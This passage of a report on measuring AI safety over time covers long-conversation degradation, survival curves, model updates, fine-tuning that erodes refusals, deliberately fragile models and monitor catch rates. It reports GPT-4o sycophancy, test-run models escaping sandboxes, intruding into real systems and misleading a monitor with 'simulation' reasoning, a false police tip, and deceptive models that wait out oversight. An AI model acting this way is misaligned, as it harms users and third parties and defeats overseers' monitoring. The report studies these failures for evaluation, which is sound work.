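OpenAI had acknowledged a similar problem in ChatGPT a year earlier. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that went against its safeguards. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that OpenAI considered the safeguards effective in short conversations.

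Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test that used long conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI based them on real situations that it chose because they were likely to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations, and reported that their safety held up better than before.

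That is good evidence of progress on difficult cases, but OpenAI does not define "reliability". If 95% is the share of conversations without an unsafe reply, one conversation in 20 contains at least one. If it is the share of replies that are safe, and failures are independent, only 8% of 50-reply conversations would have no unsafe replies. As with OpenAI's other benchmarks, neither figure would apply to ordinary traffic.

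OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced further changes to help the model notice risks that emerge gradually. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in those involving suicide and self-harm. Readers would need the starting rates to work out how many failures remain. These tests assess the model's replies, and measuring its effects on people who use it for months requires other kinds of study.

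### Survival curves

A single score also doesn't show when failures happen. Suppose 10% of one model's runs fail at the first step and none fail later, while 10% of another model's runs fail, but only after 100 steps. Both models score 90%, but the second is safer for a company whose tasks take 20 steps.

A survival curve shows the share of runs still free of violations after each step. The method comes from medicine, where researchers use it to follow patients over time. BLINDSPOT provides enough information for a rough version, because Asif and colleagues tested the same set-ups with limits of one, four and eight turns as well as at full length:

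| Model | Free of violations after 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 89% | 83% | 78% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82% | 65% | 53% | 42% |

Extrapolating from the first turn would have given the wrong failure rate over a full run for both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6. If GPT-4o had continued to fail at 5% per turn, fewer than half of its runs would have been free of violations after 15 turns, but 78% were. Claude Opus 4.6 had no recorded failures on the first turn, but 4% of its full runs contained one.

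Tasks also end at different times, and a survival curve can take account of this. At each stage, the tester divides the number of first violations by the number of runs still going:

*Share surviving a stage = share surviving the previous stage × (1 − first violations ÷ runs still going)*

In this invented example, some runs finish their task at the end of each stage:

| Steps | Runs still going, with no violation so far | First violations | Tasks finished without a violation | Share surviving |
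|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98% |
| 11–50 | 80 | 4 | 36 | 93% |
| 51–200 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 70% |

Of the 100 runs, 84 had no violation. But a customer whose tasks take 200 steps should expect closer to 70% of runs to have no violation, because many of the 84 finished before they reached the riskiest stage. The 70% estimate assumes that the runs that finished early would have been about as risky as the others if they had continued. If long tasks are also harder, testers should draw separate curves for different kinds of task.

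The end of a curve is usually its least certain part, since few runs last that long. Even if none of the 40 remaining runs had broken a rule, the 95% upper bound on that stage's failure rate would have been about 7%. Testers should therefore publish the number of runs still going at each stage. They should also say whether a step means a message, a turn or a tool call.

A survival curve tracks behaviour only up to the first violation and, like a violation count, doesn't show how severe that violation was. Developers can draw a second curve for serious violations only. Salmani and Lewis also recommend measuring whether a model recovers after partly complying with a harmful request, which matters if the user continues the conversation.

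## Does safe behaviour survive changes to the model?

A test result applies to the version of the model that was tested, and few versions stay in use unchanged for long. Developers update their models, customers fine-tune them, and anyone can alter a model whose weights (the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its answers) are public. If a model becomes less safe during a long conversation, the effect ends with that conversation, but a change to its weights affects every later user.

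### One name, many versions

Outsiders often can't tell which version of a model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer access to their own models. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one that was tested. Anthropic comes closest because it names the exact version it tested, although some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions.

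DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while replacing the model behind it, with ten documented releases in that time. DeepSeek announced the changes, so a careful customer could have followed them. A customer who tested only the first release and kept using the name would have relied on results for a model that was no longer served under that name.

A product can also change while its model's weights stay the same. The company may rewrite the model's instructions, adjust a classifier or send some requests to a different model. Filters can also differ between hosts. Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it runs OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's own service for developers doesn't apply that filter. A refusal rate measured on one service may therefore be wrong for the other.

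One person scored the companies from public documents, and some companies may keep better records privately. Those records would help their own staff but not a customer or regulator who wants to check.

### Newer versions are not always safer

Updates often improve safety, but not reliably. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 agent scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four. Several of these changes could be due to chance, but the paper treats the rises for GPT and Grok models as firm findings.

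Attack success rates also rose and fell across generations of Google's open Gemma models. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), the rate was 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were only three runs per model. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another. A team that tests a new version only with attacks that worked on the previous one will therefore probably find few violations, even if it is vulnerable to others.

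A small update can affect a model's safe behaviour as much as a new generation. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, on the same 7,826 harmful requests with the same panel of five judge models. Confirmed violations rose from 2.72% of attempts to 8.19%. About two-thirds of the extra violations came from single persuasive messages, which succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1.

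Between the two rounds, Franco also changed the model that wrote the attacks, because the first was no longer the strongest available. Some of the rise may therefore come from better attacks.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that customers who fine-tune a model for their own work can make it less safe by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. Both models then gave harmful answers more often, although the effect was smaller than after training on harmful examples. They suggested that a model may forget some of its safety training as it learns a new task, or that training for helpfulness may work against harmlessness.

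Later results vary widely. *NeST* (2026) examined ten models that developers had fine-tuned for particular purposes and found that the average attack success rate had risen from 44.5% to 53.8%. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the rate for models that process speech from single digits to as much as 87.12%, but the researchers had selected the recordings for the purpose, and an ordinary customer would be unlikely to choose such data.

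Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) provide the most reassuring evidence in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets, with five passes through each dataset. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and then less common. By the end, only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was more harmful on average than before. The two largest were about as safe as at the start, and one Qwen model had become safer. Accuracy on the new task was usually highest at the end, so customers would probably use the final version.

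Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that some apparent losses of safety were losses of competence. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one model answered harmful requests with single letters. Llama Guard, the judge, labelled many of these answers unsafe. The letter "B" is no help to a fraudster who asked for a fake bank message, so a tester who saw only the score would have looked for the wrong fault.

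Even with a sound judge, safety scores may differ between models fine-tuned in very similar ways. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisingly large differences in safety scores after trivial changes to the training procedure. A pass by one fine-tuned copy is therefore weak evidence that another would pass.

A company that offers fine-tuning can't remove the risk by screening its customers' data for harmful content. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built datasets of harmless questions and answers that weakened refusals. In one experiment, two datasets contained the same added words and answers, arranged differently. The model failed to refuse 5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench after training on one dataset and 69% after training on the other. The researchers ran each version only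 once, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. They found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage.

### Why tests before an update cannot settle the matter

These studies begin with a model that passed its tests and end with one that did worse. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), from the ICML machine-learning conference, proves that longer tests of the same kind would not solve the problem.

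They start with a set *O* of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input *x* and an output *y*. One pair might be a request for a fake bank message and a message that would work. A model *f* has static alignment if it never produces a forbidden output:

*f(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O*

Post-update alignment requires this to remain true after one step of training on a dataset *V*:

*New weights = old weights − α × gradient of the error on V*

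The gradient describes how the error changes as each weight changes, and α is the step size. The model has post-update alignment only if no step of any size makes it produce a forbidden output.

According to the theorem, static alignment doesn't imply post-update alignment, whatever *O* and *V* contain, apart from some unusual cases that the proof excludes. Under the theorem, nobody can certify post-update alignment by sending a model inputs and reading its outputs, even with unlimited attempts, because two networks can give the same answer to every input and still respond differently to training.

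A model with two weights is enough to show this:

*f(x) = w₂ × w₁ × x*

Suppose that, for an input of 1, any output above 10 is forbidden. Model A has weights of 1 and 1, and Model B has weights of 10 and 0.1. Both multiply their input by 1, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Each then takes one training step on a harmless example, in which an input of 1 should give 2. With a step size of 0.1 and the usual squared error (halved, to keep the arithmetic simple), the changes are:

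*Change in w₁ = 0.1 × (2 − 1) × w₂*

*Change in w₂ = 0.1 × (2 − 1) × w₁*

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ before the step | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output for an input of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁ and w₂ after the step | 1.1 and 1.1 | 10.01 and 1.1 |
| Output for an input of 1 | 1.21 | 11.01 |

Model A's output moves a little towards 2. Model B's output overshoots 2 and reaches a forbidden value, because the model's large first weight greatly magnifies the change in its second weight.

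The proof does the same with matrices, which are tables of weights. It multiplies one layer by a matrix *A* and the next by the inverse of *A*. This leaves the network's answers unchanged but changes the gradient used in training. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose *A* so that one training step makes the network produce a forbidden output. They also prove that the number of forbidden outputs a network can hide this way can grow in proportion to its number of spare weights.

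The definition is very strict because it allows steps of any size. Even Model A would produce a forbidden output after a step larger than about 2.16, which is more than twenty times the size of the step in the example. But a step far smaller than 2.16 is enough to make Model B produce one, so the problem doesn't depend on enormous steps.

### Fragile language models

Bakman and colleagues then built language models with this fault. They took Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B and deliberately trained a fragile version of each, which would behave well until its next update. They gave the original and fragile versions one training step on harmless data and measured the share of safe responses to AdvBench:

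| Model | Before the update | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral scored almost ten points higher than the original, so a buyer choosing between them on this benchmark would have picked the fragile one.

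The method also hid other faults. After the Alpaca update, the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6%, because it had learned to give false answers. In a privacy test, fragile versions of both models initially revealed none of the information they were supposed to have forgotten, but revealed all of it after one step.

Bakman and colleagues built these models to fail, and they do not claim that ordinary training commonly produces such models. The original Llama hardly changed in their tests and the original Mistral lost at most seven points, which is somewhat reassuring. The experiments show that a clean result cannot rule out the fault, but they do not estimate how often it occurs. A buyer has more reason to worry about weights from an unknown uploader than about a model from a developer whose training is open to inspection.

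The fragile language models are also easier to distinguish from their originals than the networks in the proof. Each scored slightly differently from its original, so a thorough enough test might tell the two apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that a dishonest developer could train the fragile model to pass any particular benchmark.

The theorem applies only to tests run before the update, though. Ordinary tests exposed both fragile models after an update. The maths column shows that the choice of update matters, because a tester who updated the models only on maths problems would have missed most of the fault.

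### When anyone can change the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control how others train it later. Someone can fine-tune a copy until it complies with harmful requests, and researchers have proposed many defences against this. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six of these defences hold when the attacker trains for longer.

The study applied each defence to four open models and attacked every defended model in three ways, which gave 72 runs. The judge, StrongREJECT, scored answers from 0 to 1 according to how useful they were for the harmful request. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after the attack than at release. The average score rose by 0.372, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520.

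The count of 72 hides how much the results varied, so a comparison with undefended models is more informative. In the most aggressive attack on Llama 3.1, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one reached 0.528. The defences had made almost no difference. Other combinations did better, or at least cost the attacker something:

| Model and defence | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
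|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Capability is the share of general-knowledge and reasoning questions the model answered correctly. After the attack, Qwen3 scored close to what guessing would give on four-option questions, so the attacker gained little of use. VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness low throughout, but it had already reduced the model's capability at release to 0.425, compared with 0.664 without the defence.

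Zloczower and colleagues say that defences generally fail because the developer has to design them around a limited attack, and the attacker then decides how long to train. The researchers' own longest attack was also limited, so they can't say whether VAA would protect Zephyr indefinitely. They ran each attack only once and used a single set of harmful examples.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) covered more models and more kinds of attack. It tested 21 open models, five of them with added defences, and counted only attacks that reduced a model's general capability by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale after at least one attack. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst result for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but the model then scored only about 0.18 on a general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 without the defence.

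Harmless fine-tuning also made the models in TamperBench more harmful. Hossain and colleagues tried many training settings and reported the worst outcome for each model, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose settings for a normal task and tracked the results. Both findings can be right, since harmless fine-tuning may usually do little damage but a lot under unlucky settings.

### Removing knowledge instead of training refusals

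O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Deep Ignorance*. Most defences train a model to withhold something it knows. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models never learned much of the material, so an attacker had less to recover.

The models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text that the researchers had removed, about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) in total. That was more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a defence applied after training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering the data took less than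 1% of the computing needed for training.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Combining the filter with Circuit Breaking helped against this, but no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The researchers also used harmless questions as a substitute for testing dangerous knowledge directly, and their models were much smaller than today's best.

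Filtering suits harms that depend on rare knowledge. It would do little to prevent the fake bank message, because a model that can write a polite reminder from a bank has the skills to write a fraudulent one.

### Testing a model that will change

The simplest precaution is to retest every version, even if only the instructions or classifiers have changed. Few attacks carried over between Gemma generations, so the team should search for new attacks as well as repeat the old test.

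If customers will fine-tune the model, testers can first fine-tune copies on similar data, such as a bank's marketing messages or a school's quiz questions, and repeat the safety tests on each copy. The customer can then test the final model. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for this purpose, argues that whoever did the fine-tuning is best placed to measure and repair the damage. A small customer may lack the staff to do this, so the developer has good reason to supply the tests.

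When testing whether safe behaviour survives fine-tuning, the number of fine-tuned copies of the model matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose a team fine-tunes 20 copies in independently chosen, representative ways, and all 20 remain safe. The 95% upper confidence bound on the share of similar fine-tuning runs that would make the model unsafe is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. Sending each copy another thousand prompts would make the team more certain about those 20 copies, but it wouldn't lower the 14% bound.

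For a model with public weights, Zloczower and colleagues recommend reporting harmfulness and capability throughout a fine-tuning attack, along with results for an undefended model under the same attack. A developer might report that a defended model's harmfulness score stayed below 0.1 for 500 steps and matched the undefended model's by step 2,000, which is much more useful than calling the model "resistant to fine-tuning". Outsiders should repeat the test because, according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers of defences have often reported resistance to thousands of steps or more where independent red-teamers found resistance to only several hundred.

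Testers should also state which changes make a result void. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that could serve as a starting point:

| What changes | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Capability or refusals shift beyond a set threshold, or a new dangerous capability appears | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift beyond a set threshold | Update the documentation |
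| The company alters instructions, classifiers, tools or routing | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

A company has to run tests to find out whether it has crossed either threshold, and it could learn to do well on those tests while its model changes in other ways. The third trigger is easier to apply, but disclosure alone seems too weak when the company has removed a classifier that blocked most harmful requests. A tester can set stricter terms, for example by stating that a refusal rate applies only to one named version with its classifier on, does not apply to fine-tuned copies, and no longer holds if anyone changes the model or the classifier.

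## What can be measured over weeks and months of use?

Tests before release use requests that someone chose, and most finish within days. After release, evaluators can study far more conversations than any benchmark contains. These conversations come from real users with their own purposes, and they continue long enough for slow effects to appear.

### A million conversations

Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations in a month. An automated monitor checks all of them and flags no harm, but it catches only half of harmful conversations. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harms it can catch is three in a million. The bound on all harms is therefore twice that, or six in a million. If the monitor checks only a random share of the conversations, the bound rises again:

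*Upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (conversations × share checked × catch rate)*

| Evidence, with no harm found | Share checked | Catch rate | Upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 benchmark prompts | 100% | 100% | about 5,700 |
| A million conversations | 100% | 50% | 6 |
| A million conversations | 10% | 50% | 60 |
| A million conversations | 100% | 1% | 300 |

Even the bound in the last row is far lower than any the benchmark can establish, and it applies to real requests. As with clustered prompts, the bound would be weaker if the conversations came from a few thousand heavy users.

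People are already exposed to harm while the developer collects this evidence. At a rate of six in a million, a million conversations would include about six that caused harm, and the monitor would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had one conversation a week, the same rate would mean 3,000 harmful conversations every week.

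The developer also has to measure the monitor's catch rate by planting harmful conversations as positive controls. If the monitor flags 10 of 20, the estimate is 50%, but the 95% lower bound is 30%. Using the lower bound raises the limit on harm from six in a million to about ten in a million. As with other positive controls, real cases may be harder to spot than planted ones.

### Releasing a model in stages

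Developers can limit the exposure by releasing a model to a small group first and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. The size of the first stage involves a trade-off. In this invented example, the true rate of harm is one in 10,000, the monitor catches half of harms, and nobody reads its flags until the stage ends:

| Conversations in the first stage | Expected harms | Chance that the monitor flags at least one |
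|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 20,000 | 2 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 6 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | nearly 100% |

A small release stage protects people but will probably miss the fault. Reading the monitor's flags as soon as they appear helps a great deal. Because the monitor catches half of the harms on average, the expected number of harms is two if the developer stops at the first flag, however rare the harm is.

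Staged release suits harms that are limited and appear quickly. It is not an acceptable way to test whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, because even one success would be unacceptable. For such harms, a developer needs enough evidence from capability tests and safeguards before the first stage begins.

The first users may also differ from later ones. People who volunteer for early access tend to be keen on the product, and an attacker may wait until the model is available to everyone.

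### An update that users liked

OpenAI had a stage of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but still missed a serious fault. The update made the model sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI missed the fault.

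OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test comparing a small number of users who had the update with users who didn't, and those who had it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI decided to trust the favourable results. Its release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

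The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The earlier results accurately showed that users liked the update, but people often like flattery, so their approval was not evidence against sycophancy. If a sycophantic update has an 80% chance of doing well in an A/B test and a balanced one has a 60% chance, a good result makes sycophancy slightly more likely, with a likelihood ratio of 1.33.

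The same weakness had affected training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's first statement, copied in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

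Real use exposed the sycophancy within days because it was common. A few hundred well-chosen prompts could probably have found it too, if anyone had scored the answers for it. OpenAI has since added such tests to its release process. It also said it would let testers' judgement block a launch even when the metrics look good, and planned an optional "alpha" stage for some releases.

### Intrusions in old test records

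Old records can also reveal faults that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then searched 141,006 old test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems at three organisations. Testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

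The earliest of these intrusions happened in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 520 runs would have had a 98% chance of containing none of the six.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a group of runs that its search had missed, including a fourth intrusion, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

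That is good evidence that such intrusions were very rare, but four known cases are too few to show how reliably the scan catches them. The scan found all four, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a catch rate as low as 47%. The team also knew about all four when it designed the scan.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives one reason for the delay. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, and only after the tests ended. It has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

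#### How much the monitors would have caught

Anthropic also ran its existing monitors on the first three incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack. It flagged only about 1% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and this misled the monitor. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions.

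Removing the reasoning would not always help. In the incident involving an unreleased research model, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not described it in its reasoning. A developer could therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate anything that either run flags.

These are shares of actions, so they can't be used directly in the formula for conversations. But they show that a catch rate measured on one kind of misbehaviour may be badly wrong for another. A developer that assumed a catch rate of 50% when the true rate was 1% would report a bound fifty times too low.

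#### What the earlier tests had shown

Anthropic saw both recklessness and biased reasoning in the intrusions, with models explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet. Its system cards had already described milder forms of both faults, but its audits before release did not show that they were this severe. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution inside the permitted area.

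The developer has now built a test for this fault. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The fault had appeared in only a handful of many thousands of runs, but it was common under the right conditions, and a small test could find it once the developer knew which conditions to create.

The percentages don't predict behaviour in ordinary use. The program running the test tries to draw out misbehaviour, and model output that describes the situation as a simulation is correct. Anthropic says it is unsure how realistic the exercise is.

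The company's interpretation of the records also changed, which shows that finding a record of an incident is not enough to establish what went wrong. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

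#### The false police tip

In a less serious case, the people affected took even longer to find out than they did with the sycophancy. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

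Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on an earlier test of whether agents turn against people, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But Anthropic had warned against relying on that kind of result. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the model's system card, which says that the model often recognised the scenarios as tests and that "we do not trust it to be representative".

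Even a trustworthy score would not have covered the error in Philadelphia, where the model submitted a form it should have left alone. The scenarios offered chances to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action found, and says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

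### User reports, incident records and repeated tests

Developers and outsiders have other sources of data besides monitors. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed them for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), using three workshops and 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six kinds, which ask whether a system:

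- still works as intended
- provides a steady service
- is clear and useful to people
- resists attack and misuse
- complies with the rules
- benefits people on a large scale

The document is official, but it mainly lists unsolved problems. Participants repeatedly asked for trusted standards, and some said it was often unclear what to monitor.

User reports can reveal faults that no monitor was designed to detect, as they did with sycophancy, but they are a poor basis for an upper bound on the rate of harm. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and some users may not know they can report a problem. The Philadelphia police could not have complained about a tip they had never seen. If one harmed user in a hundred reports the harm, user reports work like a monitor with a 1% catch rate, and few developers know what share of harmed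 users report.

Incident databases collect cases from many companies. They show that a kind of harm can happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many uses went without incident. A rising count may reflect more use or more press attention. Rao and colleagues note that each database has its own criteria, and a participant said that the records depend heavily on news coverage. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents unless the law requires it.

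An incident record can't be more complete than the disclosures it is based on. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor dated 1 September, lists three affected organisations and gives misconfigured test environments as the cause. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and put much more weight on the models' own behaviour.

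Repeated tests are the easiest source for outsiders to use because they need no private data. A team sends the same prompts to the same service every week and looks for changes. If unsafe answers to 500 prompts rise from 10 to 25, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and the company may have changed the model or its safeguards without saying so. But if each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team should expect two or three a year. It should decide in advance how large a change matters, and repeat the test before announcing one.

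### Studies that follow users

All the bounds so far count harmful conversations, but some harms may build up without any single conversation being harmful. A person could spend a year talking to a chatbot that never breaks a rule and end up lonelier, or less able to write without help. A monitor that checks conversations one at a time could catch every harmful conversation and still miss this.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that researchers should measure how people change over weeks and months of use. They group the possible harms into effects on emotions and relationships, thinking skills, beliefs, and mental health. In one of their examples, a user refers to depressive thoughts ten times. Ten references in one conversation may reflect curiosity about the subject, but the same number spread over ten weekly conversations may be a sign of growing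 risk, even though the amount of text is similar.

They compare three ways to study long-term effects:

| Method | What it does well | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Can show that the chatbot caused a change | People drop out, know that researchers are watching, and usually take part for only a few weeks |
| Field study of real use | Covers many people and natural behaviour | Other events may explain a change, and companies hold most of the data |
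| Simulated users | Exposes nobody to harm | Becomes unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal wholly new risks |

The cited trials and user studies are still short. One followed people for four weeks and measured loneliness and how much they socialised. Another looked at how three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot affected people's views of their relationships. The longest lasted twelve weeks. A null result from any of these would be weak evidence against effects that take a year to appear.

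Dropout can also distort a result. Suppose 1,000 people start a study and 100 of them become lonelier. If half of those 100 leave, along with a fifth of the others, 770 people remain and 50 of them are lonelier. The measured rate would be 6.5% instead of 10%. It could instead be too high if people who became lonelier were more likely to stay.

A trial also needs a comparison group, because some people become lonelier whether or not they use a chatbot. Field data can show that heavy users are lonelier than light users, but loneliness may be the reason they use the chatbot so much. Researchers can combine the methods by looking for possible effects in field data and then running a trial to test whether the chatbot causes them.

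Mitchell and colleagues want software to estimate people's psychological state from their conversations, so that developers can respond before harm occurs. They acknowledge serious obstacles. Someone may be depressed without writing anything that shows it, a scale developed in one culture may not work in another, and constant analysis of conversations threatens users' privacy. Their paper is a research agenda with no new measurements, so it gives reasons to measure these harms but doesn't show how common they are.

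### Would a patient deceiver pass a longitudinal test?

Watching a model for a long time might also help with the problem of models that behave well only in tests. The essay *In Search of Lost Time* proposes a "longitudinal alignment test" based on the way people come to trust each other. Someone who only pretends to be kind can keep it up for an evening, but is likely to slip over years of boredom, envy and temptation. The test would work as follows:

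1. Keep a dated record of a system's tasks, tools, incentives, failures and their consequences.
2. Train a model on everything up to a certain date.
3. Test it on the period after that date, looking for deception, manipulation and attempts to evade oversight or gain influence.
4. Repeat this for many dates.

The essay draws an analogy with Takens' theorem, which applies to systems that change according to fixed rules. If a system's state has *d* dimensions, 2*d* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct that state. A long record of a model's outward behaviour might similarly reveal what is going on inside it.

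The analogy is a reason to keep records in order, but it guarantees nothing. According to the essay itself, the theorem assumes a stable system and readings that nobody is manipulating. A developer may update a model many times, which would break the first assumption, and a deceptive model would break the second by choosing its own outputs.

The record contains people's reactions to an older model. If the new model answers differently, nobody knows what the user would have said next, so testers can replay single replies more reliably than whole histories. And because a new model is trained for each date, a series of clean results is evidence more about the training method than about any one model.

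A deceptive model that waits is a harder problem. In this invented example, trustworthy models always have a clean record. Half of deceptive models are careless, and each has a 10% chance per month of making a mistake that someone detects. The other half are patient and do nothing wrong until a particular opportunity arises, which has not happened yet.

| Clean months | Careless models that pass | Patient models that pass | Likelihood ratio |
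|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 100% | 0.77 |
| 12 | 28% | 100% | 0.64 |
| 24 | 8% | 100% | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.2% | 100% | 0.50 |

Someone who starts out 50% confident that the model is deceptive should lower that to 35% after two years. A longer record can't bring the figure below 33%, because a patient deceptive model would keep passing the test. The test is still useful for catching careless ones.

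The essay accepts that "a perfect actor might keep acting" and argues that a fault which stays hidden forever does no harm in practice. That is true, but no test lasts forever. A model might act differently when a company first lets it control payments or approve its own permissions, and its earlier record would not cover that situation.

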